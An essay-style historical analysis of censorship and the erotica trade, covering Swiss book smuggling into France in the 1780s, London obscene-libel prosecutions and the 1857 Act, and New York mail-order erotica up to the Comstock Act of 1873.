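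The licences covered only part of the trade. About a third of the surviving editions of the 660 titles they applied to were licensed. That fraction may be misleading, because buyers wore out cheap books and threw them away. Between 1778 and 1789, the government licensed 32 editions of a popular book of calculating tables, but Burrows could find copies of only five.

The second measure was much harsher. On 12 June 1783 the foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, ordered that every shipment of imported books go first to the Paris guild for inspection. His stated target was *libelles*, scandalous pamphlets about the royal family and the government, which French exiles were printing in London. He had already sent agents there, including a police inspector disguised as an umbrella salesman, to buy off or kidnap the writers.

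The order worked by moving inspection to Paris publishers, who profited from catching illegal books. Before then, the inspector had often been a provincial bookseller who profited from letting them through. A crate sent from Geneva to Lyon now had to go through Paris, even if it held only legal books.

Lawful dealers suffered too. Booksellers in Lyon claimed to have stopped importing altogether, after bringing in about 2,000 quintals a year. Those in Lille left books to rot in a damp customs house. One in Rouen calculated that the detour would add nearly 62 livres to the cost of a 600-pound crate, or about 10 livres a quintal. This was a little less than porters charged to carry harmless books over the Jura, but he also expected long delays and damaged goods.

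The STN sent an agent, J.-F. Bornand, to see what could be saved. Guards on the southern route seized the books in his trunk. After talking to the dealers in Lyon, he wrote in April 1784 that the firm would have to give up France. By the middle of 1785, the STN had stopped trying to reach Paris through smugglers in Geneva, Besançon, Dijon and elsewhere.

According to Curran, the STN's sales of Voltaire's works fell 86%, from 13,601 copies in the 1770s to 1,954 in the 1780s. Sales of d'Holbach's works fell 92%, from 2,645 copies to 203. The STN also lost regular French customers. Rigaud, Pons & Company received its last delivery in May 1784, and a dealer named Bonthoux received his in March 1785. Charmet's widow received a single volume of Raynal that July and did not order again until 1788, when she chose mostly inoffensive books.

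Burrows concludes that the two measures closed the border to both pirated and libertine books. *French censorship on the eve of the revolution* (Burrows, 2015) puts them at the centre of a policing system that made printers, publishers and writers collaborators of the state. Darnton does not dispute the effect on Swiss publishers, which he described in 1971. In 2012 he wrote that the order had "virtually closed the French market" to them.

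The drop in sales overstates the effect of the order, however. The figures cover all of Europe, and those for the 1780s include three and a half years before June 1783. The STN also suspended payments to its creditors in 1784 and printed much less afterwards. Losing the French market probably contributed to that crisis, but Darnton thinks there were other causes. Readers who wanted Voltaire could also buy a rival edition, which the playwright Beaumarchais was printing at Kehl, across the Rhine from Strasbourg.

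### Less trade, or trade by other routes?

Curran points out that Darnton never fully reconciled his account of smugglers carrying books over the mountains at night with his claim that a rule about paperwork ruined them. Darnton's best answer is that smuggling had narrow margins. Smugglers could take a few bales by mule track, but a wholesaler needed wagonloads, and wagons needed papers that looked legal. Vergennes only had to make smuggling difficult enough that it was unprofitable in bulk.

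The mountain route stayed open for a time. Michaut quoted his prices four months after the order, and in October 1784 another agent, named Faivre, promised that the STN's bales would cross the following Saturday. He was also about to bribe a customs employee to let porters through at night. The STN withdrew partly by choice. In October 1785 it told a correspondent that it would use only the official route, because it did not want to risk confiscation and fines. It added that it did not know what routes the other printers of Neuchâtel, Lausanne and Bern were using, so it evidently assumed that they still had some.

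Books also reached France by other routes, though nobody has measured them. Strasbourg had kept some independence from the crown, and Darnton found signs that the printers at Kehl got many books through Strasbourg, including political pamphlets and *libelles*. In April 1786, nearly three years after the order, the minister in charge of justice was still urging officials there to close every route. Printers in the Low Countries had always produced most of d'Holbach's attacks on religion, so a fall in the STN's sales of his books could have left much of his French readership unaffected.

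Some books were also printed inside Paris, so inspecting imports could not stop them. J.-C.-P. Lenoir, the city's police chief until 1785, complained that men at court were printing scandalous works themselves or protecting those who did. Some of this printing took place in privileged places such as the Palais-Royal, where his officers could not go. They could arrest only the hawkers, who often did not know who had written or printed what they sold.

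However, publishers in Brussels, The Hague and Maastricht wrote letters in 1783 as desperate as those from Lausanne and Geneva. They probably wouldn't have done so if they had expected to take over the Swiss trade. French presses don't seem to have taken it over openly either, since legal book production reached its lowest point that year, during a slump that lasted from about 1774 to 1786. Darnton suggests that the order may have made the slump worse, because French dealers got many foreign books by exchanging French ones for them. But the slump began about nine years before the order, so it must have had another cause as well.

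For the displacement ratio, the STN's accounts show part of the trade that the measures removed, but none of what reappeared elsewhere. The total trade in cheap foreign piracies probably fell, because they were heavy, earned little per copy and depended on wagons. Some of that demand could also move to licensed French editions, a legal substitute that the government had created in 1777.

Erotic books had no licensed substitute, and they were better suited to smuggling if buyers would pay enough extra to cover a porter's risk. Curran notes that transport costs mattered less for luxury books, which had wider profit margins. A dealer who could no longer afford to smuggle prayer books might still have profited from smuggling *Fanny Hill*. The surviving figures do not separate erotica from other books, so they cannot show whether this happened.

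In his 1971 essay, Darnton once suggested that dealers who had lost their safe business in piracies because of the order might have turned to more dangerous books for the higher profits. He relied mainly on a request for books that the STN received in June 1784 from Bruzard de Mauvelain, a dealer in Troyes. It included six copies of *Le passe-temps d'Antoinette*, a title that promised scandal about the queen, Marie-Antoinette.

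Burrows has since concluded that nobody ever wrote the book. He found no other STN customer like Mauvelain, whom the firm often disappointed. He also found no sexual libel against the queen in the STN's accounts before May 1790, or in the customs registers before 7 July 1789, a week before the fall of the Bastille. The one that then appeared in both was the memoirs of the comtesse de La Motte, first published in London in February 1789.

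Such libels did exist earlier. After 1789 revolutionaries found a large collection of forbidden works in the Bastille, including *Les amours de Charlot et Toinette*, a verse pamphlet about the queen's supposed orgies with her brother-in-law. Darnton took this as a sign that the campaign against *libelles* had been fairly successful. The inventory lists only the copies the authorities had seized, and no similar list exists of those that reached readers.

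## London: obscene libel and the raids on Holywell Street, 1708 to 1868

English courts were slower than Rome or Paris to treat obscene print as an offence. After press licensing lapsed in England in 1695, the authorities could control obscene print only by prosecution, and at first no law clearly allowed such prosecutions.

### From Read to Curll

James Read was the first publisher to face an obscenity prosecution in England. His pamphlet, *The Fifteen Plagues of a Maidenhead*, was a set of comic poems that treated chastity as a kind of malnutrition. A lower court convicted him, but the appeal judges quashed the conviction in 1708. Branaghan, in *Dirty Books (2)*, dates the case to 1707 and quotes Mr Justice Powell, who reasoned that a libel had to attack a particular person or the government, and that Read's poems attacked neither. Powell regretted that no law covered them: "I wish there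 were, but we cannot make law."

The judges changed course with Edmund Curll, a London bookseller who dealt in pirated editions, state secrets and bawdy books and had made enemies in the government. The Crown had him arrested in 1725. One of the books in the case was *Venus in the Cloister*, an English version of the convent dialogue that later appeared on the STN's secret list. Curll's lawyer argued that the common law did not punish obscenity. According to Jeffers (2024), in *"King v. Curll," Prosecuting an Infamous Publisher*, the three justices were divided in their 1727 judgment. Fortescue thought the book a great offence but could find no law against it, and Reynolds disagreed.

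Immorality had been a matter for the church courts, but the Crown won because a printed book could spread all over the kingdom and affect all the king's subjects, which made it a public matter. The decision created the offence of obscene libel.

The offence was the act of publishing, so a conviction did not ban the book, and a rival could bring out a new edition. *Fanny Hill* first appeared in 1748, and in 1856 Frances Thornhill, the daughter of the bookseller William Dugdale, told a court that she sold it in her father's shop and did not consider it obscene. She said it had coloured pictures of naked men and women, but that people could see naked figures at the Crystal Palace too.

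### What a dealer risked

England had no public prosecutor for obscene libel, and the government left the work and expense of prosecution mostly to private parties. For most of the nineteenth century that meant the Society for the Suppression of Vice, an Anglican body founded in 1802 and funded by donations and legacies. It mainly targeted the booksellers around Holywell Street, a narrow lane near the Strand, and usually prosecuted the most successful of them to get the most from its limited funds.

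In July 1857 its secretary, Henry Prichard, described its record in a letter to Lord Campbell, who read it to the House of Lords. Hansard's *HL Deb 13 July 1857*, which spells his name Pritchard, gives these figures:

- The society had brought 159 prosecutions in 55 years, and only five had ended in acquittal.
- Prison terms ran from 14 days to two years and averaged about eight months.
- The society had prosecuted at most one in six of the cases it knew about, and probably nearer one in ten, mainly because of the cost.
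- London had 57 shops selling obscene goods in about 1834, and the society had never got the number below 18 to 20.

These figures give a rough estimate of the penalty a dealer could expect. About 97% of prosecutions ended in conviction, so if the society prosecuted one known case in six, the expected penalty per known case was 8 months × 0.97 ÷ 6, or about 1.3 months in prison. If it prosecuted one in ten, the expected penalty was about 0.8 months. Adding the pillory and the fines of earlier years would raise the estimate, while counting offences the society never heard about would lower it, perhaps greatly.

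Prosecutions were also rare for the average shop. If the society had spread its three cases a year evenly over 57 shops, each would have been prosecuted about once in 20 years. With 20 shops, the figure would have been about once in seven years. But the society prosecuted some dealers far more often. Prichard mentioned one man, almost certainly Dugdale, whom it had taken to court nine times, and another it had taken seven times.

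Prichard concluded that the trade was so profitable that dealers could tolerate an occasional prison term, and that they came out knowing more about how to evade the law. He wrote that the only hope was "to make this traffic a losing speculation", which required the authorities to be able to seize the stock.

His own evidence suggests that one seizure would not be enough. In 1845 the society seized a total of 27,646 prints from two dealers, along with hundreds of books and the copper plates and lithographic stones for making more. Both dealers had large stocks again within two years. The seizures must have been expensive for them, but their businesses could evidently survive one such loss.

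Prichard was also lobbying. The society had helped to draft Campbell's bill, and Hansard's *HL Deb 4 June 1857* records a petition from it to the Lords a few weeks earlier. He had reason to show that the society was competent, because it nearly always won, but that the existing law was still hopeless. The counts of prosecutions and acquittals came from the society's records and are probably sound. "One in six" and the number of shops were his estimates, and nobody else could check them.

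At least one judge doubted the scale of the problem. Lord Wensleydale told the Lords that in 28 years on the bench he could not remember trying such a case. He thought Parliament should try heavier punishments, including flogging, before it let the police search people's homes.

### How dealers adapted

The number of shops probably fell more because the trade was changing than because of the prosecutions. Dealers advertised much more in newspapers and sold more by post, while a few firms, chiefly Dugdale's and Edward Duncombe's, took over much of the business. Goods were also becoming cheaper. In Hansard's *HL Deb 9 July 1857*, Campbell describes an illustrated book that once cost a guinea and now sold for 3s. 6d., a sixth of the price.

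Dealers adapted to each new legal power. An Act of 1838 made it an offence to show obscene articles in a shop window, and most dealers cleaned up their windows. The society then paid young men to pose as customers and buy something it could use in court. Dealers learned to vet strangers. They sold suspected agents bawdy songbooks, and an agent they recognised might leave with a religious pamphlet. By the mid-1840s the society and the police were using the songbooks to get search warrants, so the dealers hid their explicit stock. In 1851 one of Dugdale's shop-boys saw officers coming, locked them out and ran to Dugdale's other shop in the same street. When the police got there, they found a mass of books and prints burning in the fireplace.

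Vetting customers did not always protect a dealer. Duncombe, who was 63 and had recently served two years, told a court in 1856 that a stranger had kept returning to his shop to ask for obscene books by title. He said he had refused every time, and that the police then searched the shop and found nothing obscene. The stranger, a paid witness for the society, swore that Duncombe had sold him an illustrated pornographic book for thirty shillings. He added that a policeman had searched his pockets before he entered the shop.

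Dealers also mixed explicit books with material that was harder to condemn. *Managing the "Obscene M.D."* (Bull, 2017) describes how Dugdale moved from radical politics into erotica by 1827 and was selling medical works by the mid-1830s. These included guides to contraception and venereal disease, and *Aristotle's Masterpiece*, a sex and midwifery manual from 1684. Most cost one shilling or 2s. 6d., and he would post them in sealed wrappers. He promised readers "curious" and unexpurgated detail, and listed the medical works beside erotic novels and French prints.

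The medical books were profitable and also helped to sell condoms, which many of the same dealers stocked. They provided cover too, because a bookseller could defend them in court as instruction, which nobody tried to do for the novels.

Bull shows that dealers advertised under several names in political, theatrical and sporting newspapers, and that these advertisements became more common in the 1850s. The trade was underground in the sense that the police could not easily find the stock, but any newspaper reader could find out where to send an order.

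By March 1856 the society had lost patience with the law, and its agent John Stanton entered Dugdale's house with seven policemen and no warrant. They took thousands of books, prints and printing plates. Dugdale sued, and an arbitrator found only four obscene titles in the seized material, including *Fanny Hill*; most of the rest were medical books and comic tales. Dugdale won, and the society went back to Parliament to ask for the legal power to make such raids.

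### The 1857 Act

Campbell's first draft was very broad. In the July debate, Lord Lyndhurst complained that it would have let officers enter a house at any hour and search the beds with women lying in them. Under one clause, a police superintendent's belief that a house held improper publications would have been enough to justify a search. Lyndhurst also recalled Hetherington, a radical publisher who had been imprisoned for selling blasphemous penny papers. While in prison, Hetherington sent a man to buy Shelley's works from respectable bookshops, then had the booksellers prosecuted, and the jury convicted them.

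Lyndhurst's amendments tightened the bill, and the Commons added two more safeguards, which Campbell described in Hansard's *HL Deb 21 August 1857*. A magistrate needed evidence of a sale before he issued a warrant, and an owner could appeal to the quarter sessions. The final text, UK Parliament's *An Act for more effectually preventing the Sale of Obscene Books*, also required the magistrate to think the material fit for a prosecution. After a seizure, the occupier had to appear within seven days to defend the stock. If he failed, the magistrate could destroy it only after the time for an appeal had passed, and could keep some of it as evidence for a criminal trial.

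The Act did not cover private collections or define "obscene". Campbell assured the Lords that he meant it only for works written "for the single purpose of corrupting the morals of youth".

The procedure was much cheaper than a jury trial, and a dealer now risked losing his whole stock instead of a few named titles. But a customer still had to provide the evidence of a sale, so a dealer who sold only to people he knew kept much of his protection.

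### The raids

The police made the first seizures in September 1857, at six premises in Holywell Street and the adjoining Wych Street. Pryor reconstructs this and later cases from newspapers and court records.

| Date | Whom the authorities took to court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 1857 | Six dealers in Holywell Street and Wych Street | Most of the stock destroyed, nobody imprisoned |
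| November 1857 | Dealers from six premises in the same streets | Much of the stock destroyed, nobody imprisoned |
| February 1858 | Mary Elliott, John Thornhill and Thomas Blacketer | Twelve months for Elliott, six for each of the men |
| August 1859 | A young man selling songs in Huddersfield | Fine of 40 shillings |
| October 1859 | John Piper and Maurice Desplaud Roux, who sold photographs in London | Six months each |

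The first dealers to appear in court did not seem very alarmed. William Smith's lawyer agreed to the destruction of his goods but asked for the gold mounts of two pictures back, since they were worth twenty shillings each. Mary Wilson wrote that she was about to take up a more respectable way of life. Elliott, who had traded in Holywell Street for 39 years, was in court again after the November raids, and so, probably, was Dugdale's son-in-law, Thornhill. Thornhill was minding a shop for Dugdale, who was in prison. Dugdale came from his cell to claim the stock and, remarking that he "did not often get a day out", demanded to go through the books one by one with the magistrate.

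On 7 December, according to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords that Holywell Street, like Delhi in the recent siege, had taken repeated assaults but was now "in the quiet possession of the law". By then there had been two waves of raids and no prison sentences. When Elliott came up for sentence in February, she claimed to have given up the trade. The prosecutor replied that the police had searched her shop again and found new stock replacing what the magistrate had destroyed in November.

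Elliott recovered in less than three months, while the two dealers of 1845 had taken up to two years. Destroying stock was not enough to stop an established dealer, at least at first. Prison terms followed, but they required the kind of criminal charges that had existed before the Act. The Act helped the police get evidence for those charges by letting them into the back room.

Pryor found no prosecutions in the eighteen months after February 1858, and only a handful from then until 1865. The known dealers may have gone, or the authorities may have stopped looking. Campbell, the law's chief supporter, died in 1861, and magistrates were still arguing about what counted as obscene. Pryor thinks it very unlikely that the fifteen or so people who had appeared in court were the whole industry.

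The police also seized a good deal of ordinary stock. Magistrates destroyed copies of *Aristotle's Masterpiece*, and one said the title page alone was enough to condemn it. A bookseller named William Wynn complained that the police had taken the plates of Foxe's *Book of Martyrs*, a Protestant classic, because they could not read type backwards. He also said the police would seize books again after a magistrate had returned them. His confusion was reasonable, since nobody had told booksellers what counted as obscene.

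Some publishers responded by trying to stay within the law as they understood it. The editor of one edition of *Aristotle's Masterpiece* had removed every offensive passage, according to its preface dated November 1857, much as the Florentine scholars had done with the *Decameron*. Most of the edition's changes were older than the Act, so this claim may have been largely advertising. A writer in the *Saturday Review* blamed the vague law for a growing trade in goods that were suggestive but not positively indecent. If customers did switch to these goods, the displacement was benign by Campbell's standards.

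### What changed, and why

Campbell wrote in his diary that half the shops had closed and the rest sold nothing but moral and religious books. The raids hurt the old trade badly. Dugdale and Duncombe kept selling sexual material well into the 1860s, but they advertised in fewer places. Some of Dugdale's advertisements had appeared in the "flash" papers, penny weeklies full of sexual gossip, which gradually disappeared.

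The damage to the wider trade was mostly temporary, because new dealers were soon selling explicit photographs. The best known was Adolphus Henry Judge, who also called himself Delplangue. He and his four brothers produced thousands of pictures in Kentish Town, several miles from Holywell Street. One of the brothers had married another of Dugdale's daughters. The brothers sold by post under half a dozen trade names to customers of all classes across the country. In 1863, one of their advertisements in a railway journal offered "erotic photographs" and the novels of the Marquis de Sade. When the police searched Judge's house, they found only "quasi-medical" books and guessed that he kept the rest elsewhere.

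The shifts from books to photographs and from shops to the post had both begun before the Act, so the raids alone cannot have caused them.

| Change | Had it begun before August 1857? | Probable effect of the raids |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit stock leaves the shop windows | Yes, after the law of 1838 | Small |
| Dealers sell by post | Yes, with medical books and erotica in sealed wrappers | May have hastened it |
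| Dealers sell explicit photographs | Yes, from the early 1850s | May have removed some competition |
| Dugdale and Duncombe advertise less widely | No | Large |
| Flash papers disappear | Not clearly | Probably large |

Several things besides the police favoured the postal trade. A national penny post had existed since 1840, and customers could pay small sums in stamps. The government abolished the tax on newspaper advertisements in 1853, which made it cheaper to reach buyers outside London. Photography let a small workshop make pictures without an engraver or a printing press. Dealers would have had good reason to start selling photographs by post even without the Act, and American dealers and Paris exporters built up postal trades under different laws.

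The raids probably changed who ran the business more than what it sold. They destroyed the established booksellers' capital and put some of them in prison, which left customers for others to supply. Much of what followed was what criminologists call replacement. Judge's family tie to Dugdale suggests some knowledge of the trade, and perhaps some customers, passed from one firm to the other, though no surviving evidence proves it.

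Scotland is a poor comparison, even though Parliament left it out of the Act. The Lord Advocate had asked for the exemption because he considered Scottish common law adequate, and Campbell believed its powers were stricter than those in his Act. London dealers could also post their goods to Edinburgh.

The rise in photograph sales therefore sets only a loose upper limit on the displacement ratio, D. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the raids removed 1,000 sales a year and that photograph sales then rose by 800. If every new sale replaced a lost one, D would be 0.8. If 600 of the new sales would have happened anyway, D would be only 0.2. Someone who looked only at the rise in photograph sales would assume the higher figure and conclude that the raids had achieved little.

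### The Hicklin test

The courts finally defined obscenity in a case about a religious pamphlet. *The Confessional Unmasked* collected extracts from Catholic manuals for priests, with an English translation beside the Latin. It began with dry points of doctrine and progressed to detailed questions about sexual positions. The Protestant Electoral Union, an anti-Catholic group, issued it from 1865 and sold it at rowdy public lectures, some of which ended in riots. Mullin (2018), in *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked*, calculates that the union had printed 61,000 copies by December 1867, worth £3,050 at a shilling each.

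For about two years nobody used the 1857 Act against the pamphlet, although hawkers offered it in the street. Mullin infers from this that the authorities were far more tolerant than the Victorians' reputation suggests, as long as a publisher could claim some purpose other than arousal. In March 1867 the magistrates of Wolverhampton, including Benjamin Hicklin, ordered the destruction of 253 copies belonging to Henry Scott, a metal broker. The town's Recorder, a more senior judge, reversed the order because Scott had sold the pamphlet at cost and out of religious conviction.

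The case reached the Court of Queen's Bench in April 1868. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn restored the magistrates' order and said that good motives were no defence. The test was whether the material tended to deprave and corrupt people who were open to such influences and "into whose hands a publication of this sort may fall". English courts used this test until 1959, and courts in the United States and Canada also adopted it.

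The ruling did little to stop the pamphlet. The 253 copies were about 0.4% of those the union had printed. In May 1868 the police seized some 3,800 of the union's publications in Rochdale. By then the union was selling a transcript of a debate that repeated the most explicit passages. Mullin gives the transcript's price as twopence, a sixth of what the original had cost, while Pryor cites newspaper reports of a Rochdale dentist charging two shillings. In 1871 the police raided the union's office over a new edition of the original, prefaced by an account of a later trial. Yet in 1872 many London bookshops had the full text for a shilling, and a man was still selling it outside the National Gallery in 1873.

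This is a clearer case of displacement than the photographs, because the same publisher reprinted the same passages in a new pamphlet within weeks of losing in court. The trial preface also shows how a prosecution could become a selling point. But nobody knows how many copies the union sold after 1868, so total sales may have fallen even though the text remained easy to find.

### Tolerance by price and reader

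Cockburn's test depended on who might read a work, and magistrates had already reasoned this way. In 1857 one magistrate, Robert Tyrwhitt, accepted that a book from Blacketer's shop was at least half medical and might have scientific value. He ordered its destruction anyway, because Blacketer was selling it to inexperienced young men and no young surgeon would read it. Cockburn likewise said that an illustrated medical treatise might be obscene in a sense and still be lawful for the people it was meant to instruct, so long as nobody displayed the pictures where boys and girls could see them.

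Price was the easiest way to guess who would read a book. History Today's *Think of the Children!*, a review of Hilliard's book, explains that courts considered price throughout the century, so publishers put risky texts into luxury editions. One later commentator summed up the rule as "O.K. in vellum and not O.K. on paper". During the debates of 1857, *The Times* listed classical authors, including Ovid, Martial and Catullus, that it considered unsafe when sold by a low-class bookseller. Three centuries earlier, the Tridentine Index had allowed educated adults to read some of the same poets.

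Members of Parliament expected their own collections to be safe. When Lyndhurst worried about works of art, Campbell assured him that the bill would not disturb his enjoyment of his prints after Correggio, the Italian painter of mythological nudes. The Act's wording also offered some protection. In the Hicklin case, Mr Justice Blackburn explained that a magistrate had to find a work "proper" to prosecute as well as obscene, and he thought this would protect old authors such as Swift and Dryden.

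From about the middle of the nineteenth century, the British Museum kept its erotic books in a locked collection, the Private Case. It left them out of the public catalogue and produced them only for readers whom its staff approved. This was graded access, like the Church's licences to read prohibited books, and it gave scholars a lawful way to see material that the police were burning elsewhere. A curious clerk or shop assistant had no such access and was likely to write to someone like Judge instead.

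## New York and Paris: sale by post and from abroad, 1840s to 1900

New York publishers of erotica took up mail order in the 1850s, at about the same time as London's postal photograph sellers. In *Obscenity Law and Its Consequences in Mid-Nineteenth-Century America* (2007), the legal historian Donna Dennis argues that obscenity law helped to build the American trade. In her account, prosecution drove publishers to interstate mail order and led them to develop new kinds of erotic writing, while trials advertised their books.

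### The New York prosecutions

American courts adopted the English offence of obscene libel early in the nineteenth century, but New York City brought few cases before 1842. That September a grand jury indicted two publishers, Richard Hobbes and Henry R. Robinson, along with several of the shopkeepers and stallholders they supplied. The indictments of both publishers named the same nine books. Dennis infers that these were probably all the books New York publishers were selling that the authorities considered obscene.

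All nine books had first appeared in England or France, and New York publishers had probably reprinted them without permission. Congress banned the import of indecent pictures in the same year, which encouraged the trade to produce more at home. By 1860 the city's prosecutors had named 20 books in indictments. Dealers called the explicit ones "fancy" books, and a circular from about 1860 listed them at one to four dollars each. Prosecutors often chose passages in which a woman described her own desire. The indictments preserve extracts from some books that no longer survive, but they cover only the dealers the authorities caught.

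In 1846 William Haines, whom the anti-vice campaigner Anthony Comstock later called the century's most prolific pornographer, served three months in jail for selling an illustrated novel in a public square. By the 1850s fewer cases ended in prison, especially for the larger publishers, who worried more about losing their stock in a raid and about the bribes they paid to police, judges and court officers. Haines's wife told Comstock in 1872 that the couple would have been wealthy if city detectives had not extorted so much from them. For large publishers, the law mainly added irregular expenses to a business that could still make money.

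### George Akarman's postal business

Publishers first tried to protect themselves by using pedlars, who sold fancy books on the streets and docks, on trains and in hotel lobbies. If the police arrested a pedlar, the publisher could hope to stay out of the case. By the mid-1850s some publishers had begun selling by post, because Congress had not yet banned obscene material from the post and city officials had little power over a sale to someone in another state.

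George Akarman told the *New York Herald* in 1857 that he had never sold a legally condemned book in the city, and that he supplied such books only by mail, to "'gentlemen' at a distance". In late 1856 he had launched *Venus' Miscellany*, a weekly that Dennis calls the first pornographic periodical in the United States. He published it under a false name and tried to restrict it to subscribers.

The plan also affected what he printed. The "flash" weeklies of early 1840s New York had covered the city's brothels and exposed the sex lives of real people, some of whom had pressed for obscenity charges. The Commercial Dispatch, in a review of Dennis's later book, says that the flash papers made much of their income from blackmail. Akarman avoided writing about real people and rarely mentioned New York. He filled the paper with fiction and with letters in which supposedly respectable wives from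 all over the country described their affairs. He probably wrote many of the letters himself.

In September 1857 a parent complained that a child had received one of Akarman's circulars, and the police seized his stock and the contents of his post office box. They also found his subscription book, so there are more figures for his business than for most:

- The *New York Times* reported 3,300 subscribers.
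- Akarman claimed 49,000 readers, which would mean about 15 for each subscriber.
- Newspapers put his revenue at $60,000 a year and his profit at $12,000.

The revenue comes to about $18 per subscriber. Much of it probably came from books ordered through the paper or from circulars, so the *Miscellany* may have been partly a catalogue.

Akarman never went to prison, and after his arrest he went on selling erotica by post through the 1860s. Comstock's records for 1872 list him among the dealers whose stock Comstock had seized or whom he had forced out of business.

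### Did prosecution cause the move to the post?

William Sanger, a physician who studied prostitution in New York, wrote in 1858 that dealers now used the post office because police raids had made them more cautious. In their circulars, they listed titles and prices, explained how to send money, and refused to meet buyers in person because of the danger. In the circular from about 1860, the publisher likewise told buyers that they could get nothing at the office, and that every book would be sent in a strong wrapper sealed with wax.

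But a change in postal rules also gave publishers a reason to start using the mail. Dennis notes that postal regulations barred bound books until 1851. Prosecutions had begun nine years earlier, but publishers still relied mainly on shops and pedlars. They turned to mail order only after the rule changed, so evidently fear of arrest alone had not made them switch.

Sellers of contraceptives also used the post, without the same threat of arrest. Dennis found no successful New York prosecution for selling literature on contraception or abortion before the Civil War, and thinly disguised advertisements for contraceptives were common in mail circulars and newspapers. Like sellers of erotica, these sellers wanted privacy and distant customers. Some mail-order erotica would therefore probably have appeared even if New York had prosecuted nobody.

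Akarman most likely gave up local sales because he feared prosecution in the city's courts. If he had only wanted to reach more customers, he would have sold both by post and over the counter instead of giving up part of a thriving local market.

Other dealers kept that market going. According to The New York Sun's *The Height of Comstockery*, when Comstock settled in Brooklyn after the Civil War, he found stationers and pushcart vendors widely selling books such as *The Lustful Turk*, one of the nine titles from 1842. After more than twenty years of prosecutions, part of the trade was still done in person rather than by post.

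Akarman's customers are also hard to count as displaced. His subscribers lived in places such as Williamsport, Pennsylvania, and Lane Station, Illinois, and few of them can have been regular customers of the shops in New York. Although prosecution displaced Akarman, most of his buyers were new. Their purchases count toward E, the new acts that a restriction causes, only to the extent that the restriction caused them.

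That depends on when a national postal trade would have started without the prosecutions. The Civil War brought a surge of mail-order erotica to soldiers from 1861. Suppose this demand would have created a trade with 3,300 customers a year even without the earlier prosecutions, but the prosecutions made it start in 1856 instead. The prosecutions would then be responsible for five extra years of trade, or 16,500 customer-years, but not for everything the trade sold afterwards.

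### Books at the edge of the law

The same publishers also sold "racy" novels, often under a separate imprint. These were paper-covered pamphlets of fewer than 100 pages that cost 25 cents. George Thompson, one of the most prolific authors, described violence and torture in detail but stopped short of describing the sex, sometimes remarking that society would censure him if he went on. New York's prosecutors took no action against such books.

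Dennis argues that the law shaped this mixture of explicit violence and evasive sex, which the literary scholar David Reynolds had attributed to Puritan guilt. The difference in legal risk easily explains why one publisher would sell both evasive pamphlets and explicit books, whereas guilt does not. Sanger also wrote of a novelist who excited the passions while taking care to avoid "absolute obscenity".

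The genre had other sources, however. Eugène Sue's *The Mysteries of Paris* (1843) and G. W. M. Reynolds's *The Mysteries of London* (1844) were international successes that American publishers were keen to imitate. Racy novels were also much cheaper than fancy books, so they would have reached more readers whatever the law. The threat of prosecution probably affected how Thompson wrote his sex scenes more than it affected the demand for sensational novels.

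Akarman estimated that his racy pamphlets outnumbered his condemned books by nearly twenty to one. He had just been arrested and had good reason to play down the illegal side of his business, but the police found several dozen explicit volumes and several thousand pamphlets, which is at least consistent with his figure. Twenty pamphlets at 25 cents each would have brought in five dollars, two and a half times the two-dollar price of one fancy book.

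It is unclear whether this shift was benign. Each pamphlet was less explicit than the book it might have replaced, which would be an improvement by the legal standard. But Sanger thought the pamphlets did more harm because they were everywhere, while fancy books were expensive and fairly scarce.

### Trials as advertising

Newspapers often gave readers what they needed to find a banned book. In February 1855 the *New York Atlas* reported a police raid on the bookseller John Atcheson. It called for severe punishment but also printed the title of one of his books and his Nassau Street address. After the raid on Akarman in 1857, the *New York Herald* called it an "open question" whether such cases did public morals any good, since they tended to whet bad appetites.

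Readers of the *Atlas* also learned that the police had just seized Atcheson's collection. The publicity could have helped Atcheson only if some stock remained, and the report might have sent readers to another dealer or discouraged them from buying.

Dennis counts the prosecution of Frederick Hollick, a lecturer on sex and health, among those that backfired. Philadelphia indicted Hollick for obscene libel in 1846 over his book *The Origin of Life*. He skipped bail, moved to New York and later boasted that the case had made his books and lectures a hundred times more popular. *The Origin of Life* went through ten editions in one year, but *The Marriage Guide*, which he published in New York in 1850 and which nobody there prosecuted, did even better. His success may therefore have come from his skill at selling books about sex rather than from the prosecution.

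Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* is a stronger case. In 1882 Comstock's supporters used the threat of prosecution to stop a new edition in Boston. Whitman took the book to Philadelphia, where the scandal made it a great financial success. But he was already a famous poet and his book was legal in another city, so a seller of *The Lustful Turk* could not have expected the same result.

### Does prohibition create demand?

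Dennis draws on a larger argument by the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault argued that confession, medicine and the law required people to describe and categorize their desires. He concluded that attempts to control sex increased talk about it and helped to form new desires, which he called "the production of sexuality rather than the repression of sex". His argument challenged the common view that modern Europe had suppressed sex until reformers liberated it.

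Dennis also cites Georges Bataille, who held that breaking a taboo is part of the pleasure, so pornography needs the taboo it breaks. Judith Butler similarly argued that a prohibition sustains the desire it forbids. Dennis applies these ideas to *Venus' Miscellany*. In her view, prosecutors made women's accounts of their own desire more exciting by singling them out. Akarman then sold readers an entire paper of such accounts.

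The timing is a problem for this explanation. The women who narrate *Fanny Hill* and Aretino's *Ragionamenti*, a sixteenth-century dialogue between courtesans, describe sex freely, and both works are much older than New York's prosecutions. Prosecutors may have quoted female narrators because such narrators were already common in the books that sold. Akarman added narrators who were married, middle-class American women, but breaking a social rule about wives could have excited readers without any law against it.

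Foucault's argument is also hard to test because it concerns talk about sex as much as the trade in erotic books. A ban that halved sales of these books but filled the newspapers with reports of trials would support his claim about talk and still be a success for the censor. Rising sales could mean that the ban created demand, or that it failed to suppress demand that was growing anyway.

The New York records lack the sales figures needed to distinguish between these explanations, but they are good evidence that sellers used the law in their marketing. Thompson told readers what he was leaving out, and his characters mentioned banned titles that his publishers' other customers could buy. This shows what publishers thought would sell, but not how much less they would have sold if the books had been legal.

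### The Comstock Act

Publishers had also made obscenity a federal matter by selling through the mail. This was unusual at a time when local authorities prosecuted almost all crimes, according to a review of Dennis's work in Reason. Congress first banned obscene publications from the mail in 1865, because so many were being sent to soldiers. The art historian Amy Werbel, in *Authors Share Excerpts on Free Speech*, calls that law limited and says it had no enforcement mechanism.

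Comstock helped to draft a much stronger law, the Comstock Act, which Congress passed in March 1873. It covered books, pictures and objects, as well as contraceptives and drugs for abortion. It added advertisements and circulars, which postal dealers needed because they had no shop windows. According to *Comstock Law of 1873*, it also banned imports. Comstock then became a special agent of the Post Office with the power to enforce the act, and he held the job for 42 years.

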